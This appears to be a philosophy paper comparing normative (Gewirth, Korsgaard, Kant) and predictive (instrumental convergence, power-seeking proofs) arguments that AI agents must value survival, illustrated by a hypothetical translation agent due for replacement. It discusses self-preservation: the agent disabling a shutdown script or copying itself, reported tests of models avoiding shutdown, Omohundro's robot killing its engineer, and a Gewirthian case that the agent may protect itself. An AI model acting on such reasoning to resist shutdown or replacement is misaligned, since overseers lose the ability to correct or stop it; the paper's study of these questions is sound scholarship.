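# Normative and predictive readings of arguments that AI agents must value their own survival

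## Two claims made with the same words

Several arguments in philosophy and in AI safety conclude that an artificial agent must value its own survival, or must value the capacities that let it act at all. The two literatures developed mostly separately. Moral philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant ask what anyone who acts must accept, just because they act, to avoid being irrational. Researchers who study the risks of powerful AI ask what a capable system will probably do, whatever its goal. Many of them expect it to try to keep running, because a system that is off achieves very little. Both groups talk about what a "rational agent" "must" value, so readers can easily take a result from one literature as support for a conclusion in the other.

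Suppose a library sets an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions) to translate an archive of old letters, a job that will take until the end of the month. On Wednesday the agent comes across a message in its working folder in which the library's staff say they will shut it down on Friday and install a different system. Half the letters will still be untranslated. Someone hearing this remarks that a rational agent must want to keep running.

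The remark could state a *rational requirement*, something an agent must do or accept to avoid being irrational. An agent that has taken on the translation but doesn't care about being stopped on Friday would then be irrational, much like a person who intends to catch a train, knows that this means leaving now, and stays on the sofa. The remark could also be a claim that the agent has a *normative reason* to keep running, meaning that something counts in favour of doing so, whether or not the agent notices or acts on it. The unfinished letters might be such a reason. Or the remark could be a *forecast* that the agent will probably try to keep running, say by asking for an extension or disabling the script that would stop it.

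### What would count against each

English uses "ought" and "must" for both requirements and forecasts. Christine Korsgaard (1999) illustrates both uses of "ought" in *The Myth of Egoism*. We tell someone with a bad tooth that she ought to see a dentist, and we say of someone who left the office an hour ago that he ought to be home by now. If he is not home, our expectation was wrong, but he has not ignored anyone's advice.

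Korsgaard is attacking a theory that treats the dentist remark as a prediction like the other one. On this theory, the remark means that the sufferer would go if she understood her situation. Korsgaard objects that much human behaviour is predictable without being rational. If people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticized, nobody would conclude that reason requires it of them. Similarly, suppose the archive agent copies itself to another server on Thursday night because its training text was full of stories in which machines do that. A forecast that it would resist would be correct, but would not show whether the agent was rationally required to resist.

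Suppose the agent reads the message, finishes the letter it is working on, writes notes for its successor and calmly accepts being replaced on Friday. Korsgaard, following Kant, holds that a principle can be normative only if it is possible to violate it. So if there is a requirement to want to keep running, this agent has violated it, but the requirement still applies. A critic of the requirement would have to show that an agent could accept replacement without being incoherent.

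The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reports that philosophers largely agree that an agent violates some requirement if it intends an end, believes it will achieve that end only if it intends a certain means, but does not intend the means. They disagree about which requirement it violates. The archive agent fits this description only if its end is to finish the translation itself. If its end is that the letters get translated, and it thinks the new system will do that, then staying on is not a necessary means to anything it intends. Even if it intends to finish the job itself, it can do nothing about Friday without violating the requirement if it thinks the staff may well change their minds unprompted.

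An agent can also give up its goal. Deryck Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, includes this option in the principle itself, which requires an agent to take the means its goal needs or give up the goal. So calm acceptance violates this requirement only if the agent still aims to finish the work itself, sees what that would take, and doesn't attempt it. Calm acceptance might violate some other requirement, but that would need its own argument.

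Whether a claim about normative reasons is true depends on yet another set of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a drinker who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her holds gin, when it holds petrol. Mixing the petrol with tonic is coherent with her beliefs and intentions, but on a view where reasons depend on how things actually are, she has no reason to do it. Likewise, the archive agent might believe that its successor will delete the finished translations, when the successor will in fact complete the archive sooner and better. Its efforts to stay would then be coherent, but the threat to the translations that it takes as its reason would not exist.

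Even if the agent has some reason to continue, the library's right to choose its own software may outweigh that reason. Watching what the agent does on Friday would not settle whether it has such a reason or whether the library's right outweighs it.

We can test the forecast that an agent will resist shutdown by watching what the agent does. Calm acceptance is evidence against the forecast, but how much it counts depends on how strong the forecast was. One calm agent refutes the claim that agents will certainly resist, but only weakens the claim that they probably will. If a hundred out of a hundred agents stayed calm, even the weaker claim would be hard to defend.

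Why the agent stayed calm matters much less here than it does for a requirement. Korsgaard imagines a woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka. She has made a mistake, but by her own lights the action makes sense, so she is not irrational. An archive agent that misreads the date and does nothing has made a mistake of that kind, and has broken no requirement. It still goes down as a case in which someone predicted resistance and none came. (The forecaster might reply that the prediction only covered agents that know when they are due to stop. That is a fair amendment, but it makes the forecast narrower.)

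Something close to the archive story has already happened. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes tests in which leading AI models sometimes avoided a shutdown that would interrupt their work. A team at Google DeepMind found that the models stopped doing this once they learned they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. This is limited evidence about what such models do, because it comes from one kind of task, and it has no bearing on whether the models were irrational to comply.

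### Agency, survival and goals

"Survival" is also ambiguous. People who argue about whether an AI would value its survival may mean that it values its own agency, that it acts to stay in operation (*self-preservation*), or that it acts to keep its present final goals, those it pursues for their own sake, from changing (*goal preservation*). These often occur together in humans, which is perhaps why they are so easy to confuse, but one can occur without the others, and in software this happens fairly easily.

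On Beyleveld's account, an agent can value its agency and still let itself be switched off. Beyleveld defends the theory of Alan Gewirth, who held that every agent must value the general conditions it needs to act successfully, including life. For Beyleveld, this does not create a duty to stay alive. An agent is free to decline to defend those conditions if it is willing to suffer the damage to its ability to act and other agents do not lose theirs against their will. So the archive agent could sincerely object to someone feeding it false dictionaries or coercing it into mistranslating a letter, and still consent to being switched off on Friday.

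In some human cases, respect for rational agency conflicts with prolonging life. David Velleman argues on Kantian grounds, in *Against the Right to Die*, that respect for a person's dignity can require others to help that person die when the dignity is being irremediably compromised. He thinks this happens only in circumstances that are also likely to damage the person's capacity for fully rational and autonomous decisions. If he is right, someone who takes rational agency very seriously may for that reason not favour prolonging a life in every condition.

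Even a simple program can stay in operation without valuing agency. A short script that relaunches itself whenever someone closes it is very good at staying in operation, but hardly anyone would say it values its agency.

An agent can also survive without keeping its goal. Suppose the library changes its plans, keeps the agent, and retrains it on Friday to catalogue maps. The system may run for years, but it will no longer have the goal of translating the letters. An agent that cared only about running would have no reason to avoid the retraining, whereas one that cared only about translating the letters would have nearly as much reason to avoid it as to avoid deletion.

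In the opposite case, the agent stops running but its goal is preserved. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that software can copy itself exactly, so preserving any particular running copy need not matter much as a means to its goals. He calls keeping one's final goals "in a sense even more fundamental than survival". The archive agent might therefore spend Thursday making sure that its successor will care about the letters exactly as it does, then be shut down on Friday without losing anything it wanted. Bostrom adds that for such agents, the continuity of their goals might itself be a key aspect of survival. How sharply preserving goals differs from surviving therefore depends on what counts as the same agent.

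Valuing one's agency is also different from valuing one's current goals. The things Gewirth thinks an agent must value are useful for any purpose, so an agent can value them and still abandon its current purpose. The archive agent might, using its own judgment freely, lose interest in the letters. Bostrom lists cases in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals, for instance to make its promises credible to others or because it wants to become the sort of agent that acts from compassion. An agent could also protect its goal by giving up much of its freedom. The archive agent would do this if it asked its engineers to lock the translation goal in place and remove its ability to consider any other task.

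A proof about one of these does not prove another. Even if Gewirth is right about what the archive agent must value, it does not follow that reason requires the agent to resist on Friday. Showing that the agent *will* resist would take a further argument.

### The two families of argument

Gewirth's is the best-known normative argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out his claim that every agent, reasoning from its own standpoint, must regard freedom and well-being as necessary goods, and must in the end respect all other agents' rights to them. Korsgaard belongs to a neighbouring group, the constitutivists, who think that some norms bind every agent because of what it is to be an agent or to act. She compares principles of reason to English grammar, which describes how people put sentences together insofar as they are speaking English, though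 they can get it wrong.

In this family of arguments, "must" expresses a requirement that an agent can fail to meet, as the defenders themselves insist. Gewirthians call a judgment *dialectically necessary* when an agent cannot reject it without contradicting the claim that it is an agent. Beyleveld notes that "it is dialectically necessary for me to do Z" does not mean "I necessarily do Z", since an agent can fail to do Z and still be an agent.

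The predictive family is called *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that a few means, including survival, serve almost any final goal, so capable agents will widely pursue them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in 2008, and Bostrom gave the standard statement. An agent that places no value on survival for its own sake may still protect itself, since it can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist. Bostrom says he focuses on skill at prediction and planning, rather than rationality in some richer sense, because he is asking what different kinds of systems would do.

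Bostrom's statement of the thesis still contains an inference. He writes that certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), separates the two claims, calling the one about usefulness Goal Realization and the one about what agents will probably do Goal Pursuit. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but concern for other people's welfare and the rule of law would keep Thorstad from robbing a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it. The archive agent may likewise want both to finish the letters and to do as the library asks, so it might never use a means that would be very useful for finishing them.

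Published work sometimes shifts between the normative and predictive readings. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) sets out to refute "the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals", which reads like a forecast. But its objection is about rational requirements, namely that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a *required* means to any goal it has. When a reader in an online discussion of the paper likened the argument to an earlier theorem about agents that modify themselves, Rhys Southan replied that the paper claimed only that it would not be instrumentally irrational for AIs to abandon their goals, not that they will. A developer could accept this argument and still not know whether a deployed system will guard its goals.

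One question is what goes wrong when somebody reads a requirement as a forecast, or a forecast as a requirement. The other is whether the normative arguments, if they succeed, would support any forecast at all. Suppose Gewirth or the constitutivists are right, and the archive agent must value its agency. That alone doesn't give anyone grounds for expecting it to do one thing rather than another on Friday. They would at least need a *linking premise*, a claim that connects the requirement to the behaviour, for example that this system accepts the requirement and acts on what it accepts. Whether any such premise is true of AI systems depends in large part on how those systems work.

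## What Gewirth and the constitutivists say an agent must value

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth looks for a moral principle that binds people whatever they want and wherever they grew up. He hopes to derive it from the fact that people act for purposes, since even burglars and people who think morality is an illusion do this. He therefore asks what people must accept simply because they act.

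The argument runs in the first person, and any agent can take the speaker's part:

1. I am doing something voluntarily, for a purpose I have chosen.
2. My purpose is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve this purpose or any other.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods, and I must have them.
5. So other agents ought not to interfere with them. I have a right to them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
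7. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

Anyone who follows the argument to its conclusion has accepted the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC), which requires them to act in accord with other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own.

The opening steps assume very little, because "good" here means only worth achieving by whatever standards the agent has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who eats and drinks as much as he can, knowing that it is bad for him. He still counts his purpose as good in this sense, or he wouldn't pursue it.

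Gewirth defines freedom as an agent's control over its behaviour through its own informed and unforced choice. Coercion takes this control away, and deception or addiction can too. Well-being has three levels. The basic level includes life, health, mental equilibrium and the things that sustain them, such as food and shelter. Survival enters the argument as one of these basic goods. The middle level is keeping what one already has, which theft and broken promises threaten. The highest level is whatever expands one's capacity to act, such as education, self-esteem and wealth.

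Different agents need different things to meet these conditions. Beyleveld points out in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* that humans need air of a certain composition, but an agent with a different biology might not, and that peanuts nourish some people and endanger others. The archive agent from the library example would presumably need electricity, working memory and access to the letters, if it is an agent in Gewirth's sense at all.

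In *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, Bauhn (2024) argues that a prudent agent knows its purposes may change and wants to be able to achieve the later ones too. It therefore has reason to protect the capacities it will need whatever it ends up wanting. Bauhn uses this to explain why an agent should care about what agents in general need, and not just claim a right to whatever its current purpose requires, such as the personal trainer a climber might need to get up the Matterhorn.

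Bauhn's reasoning is convincing for a person with decades ahead of them, but less so for an agent whose only purpose is to translate one archive by the end of the month and which expects to have no purposes afterwards. Such an agent still needs freedom and well-being to finish the translation. But prudence about its future gives it no reason to protect anything more, because Bauhn's reasoning starts from an agent that already expects to go on.

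### Why the conclusion is stated from the agent's standpoint

Gewirth argues that each agent must *judge*, from its own standpoint, that it has a right to freedom and well-being. This judgment is dialectically necessary, meaning that an agent who rejects it contradicts its own claim to be an agent. Gewirth does not infer the right itself from the fact that agents need freedom and well-being, because he accepts that nobody can derive an "ought" from facts alone.

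A researcher can report that an agent must accept a certain judgment without accepting it themselves or holding that it is true. Similarly, a chess player who thinks bishops may move like rooks has not understood what playing chess is, and an onlooker can point this out without treating any rule of chess as binding on themselves.

Beyleveld marks this by putting the judgment in curly brackets, followed by the agent's name, so {I have a right to freedom and well-being}Agnes means that Agnes has to accept that judgment. Many misreadings of Gewirth come from dropping the brackets, which turns a claim about what Agnes has to accept into a claim that she has the right.

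Gewirth did not think the brackets made the result any less practical. He argued that an agent ought to do what it is rationally justified in thinking it ought to do, which is whatever it logically must accept that it ought to do. This seems right for the agent doing the reasoning, since it can reason only from its own standpoint. David Enoch objects that a being could be unmoved by the contradiction and ask why it should care about being an agent. For an observer, though, the brackets matter a good deal. From {I ought to protect my memory}Agnes, the observer learns that Agnes would be irrational to deny the bracketed claim, but not whether Agnes has noticed this or will act on it.

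### The instrumental core

Beyleveld divides the argument into three stages. In stage I, the agent must accept that it ought to defend the generic conditions of its agency (freedom and well-being) from interference against its will. In stage II it must claim a right to those conditions, and in stage III it must grant every agent the same right.

Stage I needs only two premises. The first is the familiar requirement that an agent take the means to its purpose or give up the purpose. The second is that some conditions are necessary for successful action, whatever the purpose. Together they imply that an agent ought to defend those conditions unless it is willing to lose some of its general ability to act.

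So at this stage, the archive agent ought to look after its memory because it needs memory to achieve its purposes, much as a carpenter ought to look after a saw. The premises don't imply that agency is valuable in itself. Beyleveld says explicitly that the argument does not presuppose that agents have value, and that Gewirthians don't assume agents necessarily want to remain agents.

This is very close to the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. Both start from the observation that a few things are useful for almost any purpose, which is roughly what Thorstad calls Goal Realization. The gap between Gewirth's "necessary" and Bostrom's "useful" is narrow. Beyleveld counts a condition as generic if lacking it would to some degree impair an agent's ability to act, or to act successfully, whatever its purposes, so even a good backup system could qualify.

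Bostrom infers that many capable agents will probably pursue these means, whereas Gewirth infers that any agent must accept that it ought to defend them. If the archive agent carelessly lets its memory fill with junk until it can hardly work, that is slight evidence against Bostrom's inference. It is not evidence against Gewirth's argument, which implies that the agent did something it ought not to have done.

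Because of the "unless" in stage I, an agent can comply either by defending the conditions of its agency or by being willing to lose them. The number of agents that choose the second option doesn't affect Gewirth's argument, but a forecaster would need to know it, because the forecast of self-preservation would fail if most agents chose that option.

### From a necessary good to a right

According to Beyleveld, most critics accept something like stage I but object to what comes after it. The best-known objection is Bernard Williams's, from *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

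If the archive agent and a second agent, which catalogues maps, both need the library's one fast server, each has reason to want it and to oppose losing it. But neither has to think the other would be doing wrong by using it. Williams objects, as Beyleveld reports it, that my needs are not necessarily reasons for anyone else to do anything. I can refuse to grant others a right to interfere with me without claiming a right against them, because I might make no claims about rights at all. Williams adds that if wanting freedom were enough to ground a right to it, I would also have to claim a right to each of my particular purposes, since I want those just as much and they are why I need freedom.

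Beyleveld agrees with all of this, but replies that Williams has refuted an argument that Williams himself constructed. On Beyleveld's account, an agent's need determines *which* things it claims a right to, but it must claim a right at all because it cannot both understand itself as an agent and reject the conclusion of stage I.

The difference matters when agents have to extend the right to others. If Albert says he has the right because his name is Albert, he implies that he would lack it under another name. But if Gewirth is correct so far, an agent has to claim the right in every circumstance, so Albert can't accept that implication. He has to treat being an agent as enough to have the right, and so he has to grant it to Brenda, who is also an agent. Williams accepts this last step but disputes the assumption that Albert had to claim a right in the first place.

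Beyleveld offers three arguments for that. The simplest is that an agent can't keep the conditions it ought to defend if others take them away, so it must hold that others ought not to take them. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. The archive agent can't finish the letters without power, so it ought to want a backup battery, but this doesn't show that the map agent has a duty to leave the socket alone.

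Another argument, from consistency of attitude, is that an agent must oppose interference with the generic conditions of its agency, and Beyleveld holds that only claiming a right expresses that opposition. But someone can oppose an action without claiming a right against it, as a goalkeeper firmly opposes the other side scoring without believing that the other players have a duty to miss.

The most recent argument, from Beyleveld, supposes that Agnes had to treat Brian's need for the generic conditions exactly as she must treat her own. She would then have to grant Brian a right to them. Beyleveld infers that her attitude to her own need must have amounted to claiming a right all along. But before the supposition, Agnes had only a duty concerning her own conditions. The supposition adds a duty concerning someone else's, and duties of that kind are what make something look like a right. Since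 this duty comes from the supposition, it can't be used to show what her attitude was before.

Beyleveld also thinks that an agent can go straight from stage I to granting everyone the right, without first claiming one for itself. The disagreement then becomes whether an agent that must accept an "ought" about its own conditions must also accept every other agent's "ought" as a reason for its own actions.

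Stages II and III are therefore much less secure than stage I. This weakness has limited bearing on how an agent should regard its own survival, because only stage I of Gewirth's argument concerns how an agent should treat its own agency. The later stages concern how others must treat the agent, and even if they succeed, the agent can waive the rights they establish.

### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

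Korsgaard thinks Gewirth's argument fails at about the same point. In her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, she says that I can be required by consistency to admit that your humanity matters for you as mine does for me, while each of us still has only our own reasons. (Beyleveld replies that Korsgaard, like Williams, is criticizing an argument Gewirth never made.) Her own argument for the value of agency starts earlier, with what happens when somebody reflects.

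Korsgaard holds that non-human animals act on their desires, while a human being can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. To answer, the person needs some principle for choosing among desires. That principle comes from what Korsgaard calls a *practical identity*, a description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living. For example, someone who values being a psychiatrist has a reason not to pass on what patients say in confidence.

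Most of these identities are optional. Korsgaard notes in the book version of the lectures that falling in love with a Montague may make someone think that being a Capulet doesn't matter after all (quoted in Baiasu 2016, *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy*). But nobody can drop every identity and still have reasons to act. The need to have *some* identity comes from being a reflective creature that needs reasons to act, not from being a Capulet or a psychiatrist. So anyone who treats any identity as a source of reasons must also value being that kind of creature, which Korsgaard calls valuing one's humanity. "Humanity" here is Kant's term for the capacity to choose ends through reason, so it seems a machine could have it.

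If the archive agent could reflect in this way, it might ask why it should finish the letters, and answer that it is the archive's translator. It could then ask why being the translator should count for anything, and would eventually find that it needs some such role to have reasons at all. If it carries on working, it has in effect endorsed being something that needs such a role. As Kerstein (2020) describes in *Korsgaard's Kantian Arguments for the Value of Humanity*, Korsgaard thinks that unless we take humanity to be valuable, we have no reason to do anything.

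Her readers have long objected that a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. A concert depends on air to carry the sound, but people who love the concert for its own sake need not love air for its own sake. Similarly, all valuing might depend on humanity, and an agent could still be indifferent to humanity except as a means.

In response to the objection, Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, no longer relies on the general claim that whatever makes value possible must be valuable. She now argues that we value people in a special way, by treating what they choose and care about as worth something. So if I treat my interests as worth pursuing just because they are mine, I am already treating myself the way I treat people I value.

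This is an improvement, but a lot depends on "for no further reason". Someone who translates old letters because historians will learn from them has a further reason. Korsgaard would ask where the value of historical knowledge comes from, and she rejects the view that such things have value independently of anyone's valuing them. A reader who accepts that view can stop at the value of historical knowledge, without reaching the value of their own humanity. So an analysis of what agents are like isn't enough for the argument. It also has to assume that things have value only because someone values them, which philosophers have long disputed.

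Baiasu raises two other difficulties that bear on survival. Korsgaard's argument starts from the fact that we act and infers what makes that possible. But we might not have acted, so the commitment she derives from that fact is conditional too. She herself writes that you must endorse your humanity "if you are to act at all". This requirement applies to agents while they act and doesn't require them to keep acting. She later wrote that human beings are "condemned to choice and action", which would mean that humans always meet the condition. It is harder to say this of a program that its operators can stop partway through a word.

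The other difficulty is that whatever makes all action possible also makes wrong action possible. If the archive agent must value its humanity to do anything at all, then it does so both when it sabotages the shutdown script and when it writes careful notes for its successor, so that value gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

Samuel's *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* (2023) reports a near-consensus that nothing substantive follows from a conception of agency thin enough for everyone to accept. Samuel thinks this verdict misjudges Korsgaard's aim, which was to explain why moral facts have a grip on us when facts about numbers don't. That defence is fair, but Samuel also thinks the Kantian version has a problem because determinate norms cannot be derived from agency. The same problem would apply to a norm as determinate as "resist being replaced".

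### Velleman's constitutive aim

Velleman, whose Kantian argument about the right to die was discussed earlier, is a constitutivist of a different sort. He starts from belief, which aims at truth. Somebody who doesn't care whether a thing is true may be imagining it or hoping for it, but doesn't believe it. In *Practical Reflection* (1989) and later work, he proposes that self-understanding plays the same part in action. Agents want what they do to make sense to them, given their idea of what they are like. Reasons for an action are the considerations in light of which it would make sense.

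How this applies on Friday depends on how the archive agent sees itself. If it sees itself as temporary help, tidying its files and leaving makes sense. If it sees itself as the last guardian of the letters, it may find blocking access to the folder more intelligible.

The comparison with belief suggests that an aim at self-understanding doesn't give an agent a reason to survive, even though a system that is off can't understand itself. Belief's aim at truth governs how we form beliefs, but few people think it obliges us to live longer so that we can form more of them. Similarly, an aim at self-understanding would govern what an agent does while it is acting.

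### What an agent may do with its own agency

The texts do address giving up one's agency directly, and Gewirth's tradition and Kant's disagree about it.

Beyleveld (2016) argues in *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason* that an agent's freedom not to defend its own conditions includes harming or even killing itself, provided it does so voluntarily and without disproportionate damage to other agents' conditions against their will. This follows from the "unless" in stage I. When the requirement to defend one's conditions is extended to all agents, so is the exception for willing agents, which gives each agent authority over what happens to its own conditions.

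Gewirth may not have gone so far. His wording of the PGC includes the agent's own rights alongside those of others, and Beyleveld acknowledges that Gewirth was drawn to the idea of strict duties to oneself. But if stage I rests only on taking the means to one's purposes, it is hard to see where such duties would come from.

On this reading, an archive agent that is content to stop on Friday does nothing wrong. But stopping could be wrong if one of the remaining letters gave the position of a forgotten wartime minefield near a village and no other system could read the writer's shorthand. People could die if the agent stopped without telling anyone, so the PGC might well require it to translate that letter first, or to tell the staff why Friday is too soon. The agent would owe this to the villagers, and it could stop once somebody had the location.

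Suppose the agent is unwilling to stop. If it really is an agent, and if stages II and III succeed, then permanently switching it off interferes with its basic well-being, and the library needs a justification. Gewirth ranks conflicting rights by how much successful action depends on what they protect. The Internet Encyclopedia illustrates this with a drowning child, whose life outweighs the rescuer's interest in dry clothes. By that ranking, a life would outweigh the library's interest in newer software. A Gewirthian could reasonably conclude that the library ought to wait, and perhaps that the agent may protect itself.

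That result is stronger than one might expect from the PGC, but most of it concerns what the *library* must do. It gives the agent at most a permission, which the agent can decline to use. The result also assumes that stopping the agent is like a death. If the library keeps the files and could restart the same system in the spring, it might be more accurate to say the agent is suspended.

Kant is stricter. His formula of humanity requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves as well as in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. He concluded that a person may not maim, damage or kill himself, except in certain cases to do with saving life. Beyleveld restates this in Gewirth's vocabulary as a rule that an agent may not, even willingly, damage its generic conditions or permit others to damage them, unless that is necessary to protect itself or someone else from equal or greater harm.

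By this standard, the archive agent's calm acceptance seems questionable. It is allowing itself to be destroyed so that a library can have a better translation system, and slow translations are a lesser harm than its destruction. Of all the arguments, this one comes closest to supporting "resist replacement".

But the same formula also protects the staff, which limits what the agent may do. Korsgaard compares using force on people to depriving them of a vote, and deceiving or coercing them to tampering with the ballot. So the agent may not threaten anyone or lie about its progress to gain time. Secretly disabling the script or hiding a copy of itself on another server would normally involve deceit too. The agent can only object openly and ask the staff to reconsider. If they go ahead anyway, the agent has not permitted what they do.

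Kantians also disagree about Kant's ban on suicide. Beyleveld argues that an agent who voluntarily uses itself as a means also treats itself as an end by choosing to do so, so it can't be treating itself *merely* as a means. Korsgaard reaches a similar position by distinguishing two ways of valuing humanity. We might value it as a precious property, the way some people value their intelligence and avoid drugs that would damage it. Killing oneself would then be throwing away something valuable. Or we might think of humanity as a standing, like citizenship, which gives its holder the authority to decide what is worth pursuing. Korsgaard asks why, on that view, a human being shouldn't have the standing to confer value on her own death, if she breaches no other duty. She thinks the idea of standing fits Kant's argument better, and she declines to defend the ban.

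Even where the ban holds, an agent can obey it without valuing survival. Langton (2007) discusses Maria, a correspondent of Kant's, who told him she would have ended her life if she hadn't read so much of his work. Langton says his writings had given her reasons against taking her life but seemingly none that made it worth living. An agent could obey Kant's rule in the same way, continuing to run without caring about anything that running made possible.

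Korsgaard also describes cases in which something matters more than survival. Some actions would destroy the identity under which a person values herself, and to lose that identity, she writes, is to be "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead". If the archive agent thinks of itself above all as an honest servant of the library, tricking the librarians to survive could be such an action.

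Korsgaard's lectures best support valuing survival where they discuss organisms. Following Aristotle, she describes a living thing as one whose organization serves to keep it in existence. A hungry animal's reason to eat is that it will die if it doesn't, and it feels the force of that reason without being able to state it. Human beings depend on their animal nature for everything else they are, so she concludes that they must value that nature if they are to value anything. But this argument depends on what it is to be an animal, which is more than being an agent. The archive agent relies on the library's technicians to power and repair it until Friday, and nothing in its own design need serve to keep it in existence.

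## Instrumental convergence as a forecast about capable agents

The forecast of self-preservation covers even agents with no built-in tendency to preserve themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives* (published in a conference volume in February 2008), Omohundro (2007) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have several "drives", including self-protection. A drive here is a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it.

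Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, applies this to a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so letting that happen is one of the worst things it can do by its own standards. It will therefore try hard to avoid being turned off. The argument doesn't require the robot to fear anything, and it applies equally to neural networks and theorem provers.

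In a later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that if the robot expects its engineer to keep trying to unplug it, it will have a motive to kill the engineer, since a goal that counts only chess games gives no negative weight to murder. The robot might also copy itself, but it would still usually protect the original, because it can be surer of its own commitment to chess than of anyone else's.

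Omohundro expects real systems to behave like this robot because he thinks self-improving systems will become more rational over time. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money without ever getting anywhere better. Omohundro thinks a system that inspects its own design will want to remove such flaws and will end up maximizing *expected utility*, which means choosing the action with the best average result, weighted by probability. Philosophers dispute whether capable systems must end up that way, but this is a claim about how systems will develop, which is the kind of claim a forecast has to rest on.

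Omohundro words the conclusion sometimes as a forecast and sometimes as advice. In the talk, Omohundro says that the robot *will* resist. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro writes that if your goal is to play good chess and you can't play when you are off, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". This is hard to disagree with as advice to something that cares only about chess, but it would still be good advice if the robot let someone unplug it. To predict that the robot will resist, we must also assume that it can work out what would serve its goal and acts on the answer. Omohundro also excludes a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, as irrelevant to most real systems.

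### From useful to likely

Bostrom's version is more cautious. He applies it to agents whose goals extend into the future, and concludes only that they would care about survival "to some degree" in a fairly wide range of conditions. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns because the trouble from not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file.

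Bostrom presents convergence as one of several ways to predict what a very intelligent system would do. If we knew its designers had succeeded in giving it a particular goal, we could predict that it would pursue that goal. If someone had made it by copying a human brain, we could expect roughly human motives. Convergence is meant for cases where we know almost nothing about the system's goals. Bostrom thinks it becomes more useful as systems become more intelligent, because they will be better at recognizing what would help them achieve their goals.

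Bostrom's thesis infers Goal Pursuit, the claim about what agents will probably do, from Goal Realization, the claim about what would help them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow rejects this inference. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve all sorts of ends, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, still being on at the end of the month would help the archive agent finish the letters. But if the only way to stay on is to spend Wednesday and Thursday attacking the library's server, with little chance of success, the agent would do better to translate as many letters as it can before Friday.

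Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligent agent would find such costs low. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so the objection assumes something about the agent's desires. That seems right for some costs, since an agent that hates deceiving people won't hate it less for being good at it. But greater skill makes an attack faster and less likely to fail, which matters for nearly any goal.

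The same gap is easy to miss in the phrase "the agent will be incentivized to survive", which could mean that survival would help the agent or that the benefits of trying to survive outweigh the drawbacks. The first claim is much easier to defend, but only the second bears on what the agent will do. Thorstad points out that several recent authors define instrumental convergence only as a claim about what would be useful to agents, and then assume or argue that agents will act accordingly.

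### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced the informal argument with a proof. The paper uses a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each, set by a *reward function*. An *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects the most reward. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. The paper proves that in many such environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For agents that maximize their average reward over the long run, most reward functions favour heading for larger sets of final states.

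Suppose Friday can lead to four final outcomes for the archive agent. If it lets the staff shut it down, the new system finishes the letters. If it stays on, it can choose to finish the letters itself, catalogue the library's maps, or play chess against itself forever. We know nothing about what it values, so we assign each outcome an independent random number between 0 and 1.

Two of these numbers will almost never be equal, so one outcome will be the best. Since we drew all four numbers in the same way, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/4, and staying on with probability 3/4. If staying on led to nine outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 9/10. The agent doesn't value being on, but it stays on because its favourite outcome is probably one it can only reach that way.

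The figure of 3/4 holds for any four different values, not just numbers between 0 and 1. With 10, 6, 3 and 1, for example, there are 24 ways to assign the values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them give the 10 to an outcome that requires staying on. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour something, they mean that most rearrangements of the same values favour it. The effect depends on the agent caring where it ends up. If it cared only about the next state, it would be comparing one state in which it is on with one in which it is off, and the odds would be even.

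The 3/4 probability that staying on is best depends on the assumption that the value of shutdown is drawn from the same range as the values of the other three outcomes. Suppose the developers rewarded the agent for stopping when asked, so that we should draw the value of shutdown from between 0 and 2 and the other three values from between 0 and 1, as before. Half the time, the value of shutdown is above 1, so shutdown is best. In the other half, shutdown is still best a quarter of the time. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 5/8, and the probability that staying on is best falls from 3/4 to 3/8, although the agent has the same options as before.

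Training is unlikely to treat all four outcomes alike, because it consists largely of making some outcomes more attractive to a system than others. This could make shutdown more or less likely. For example, if the developers rewarded the agent only for finishing jobs, training might make the outcome in which it finishes the letters itself more attractive, and the probability of staying on would then be higher than 3/4. Turner and colleagues recognize that our expectations should depend on our prior beliefs about the reward function, and they left it to later work to apply their theory to the policies that real systems learn.

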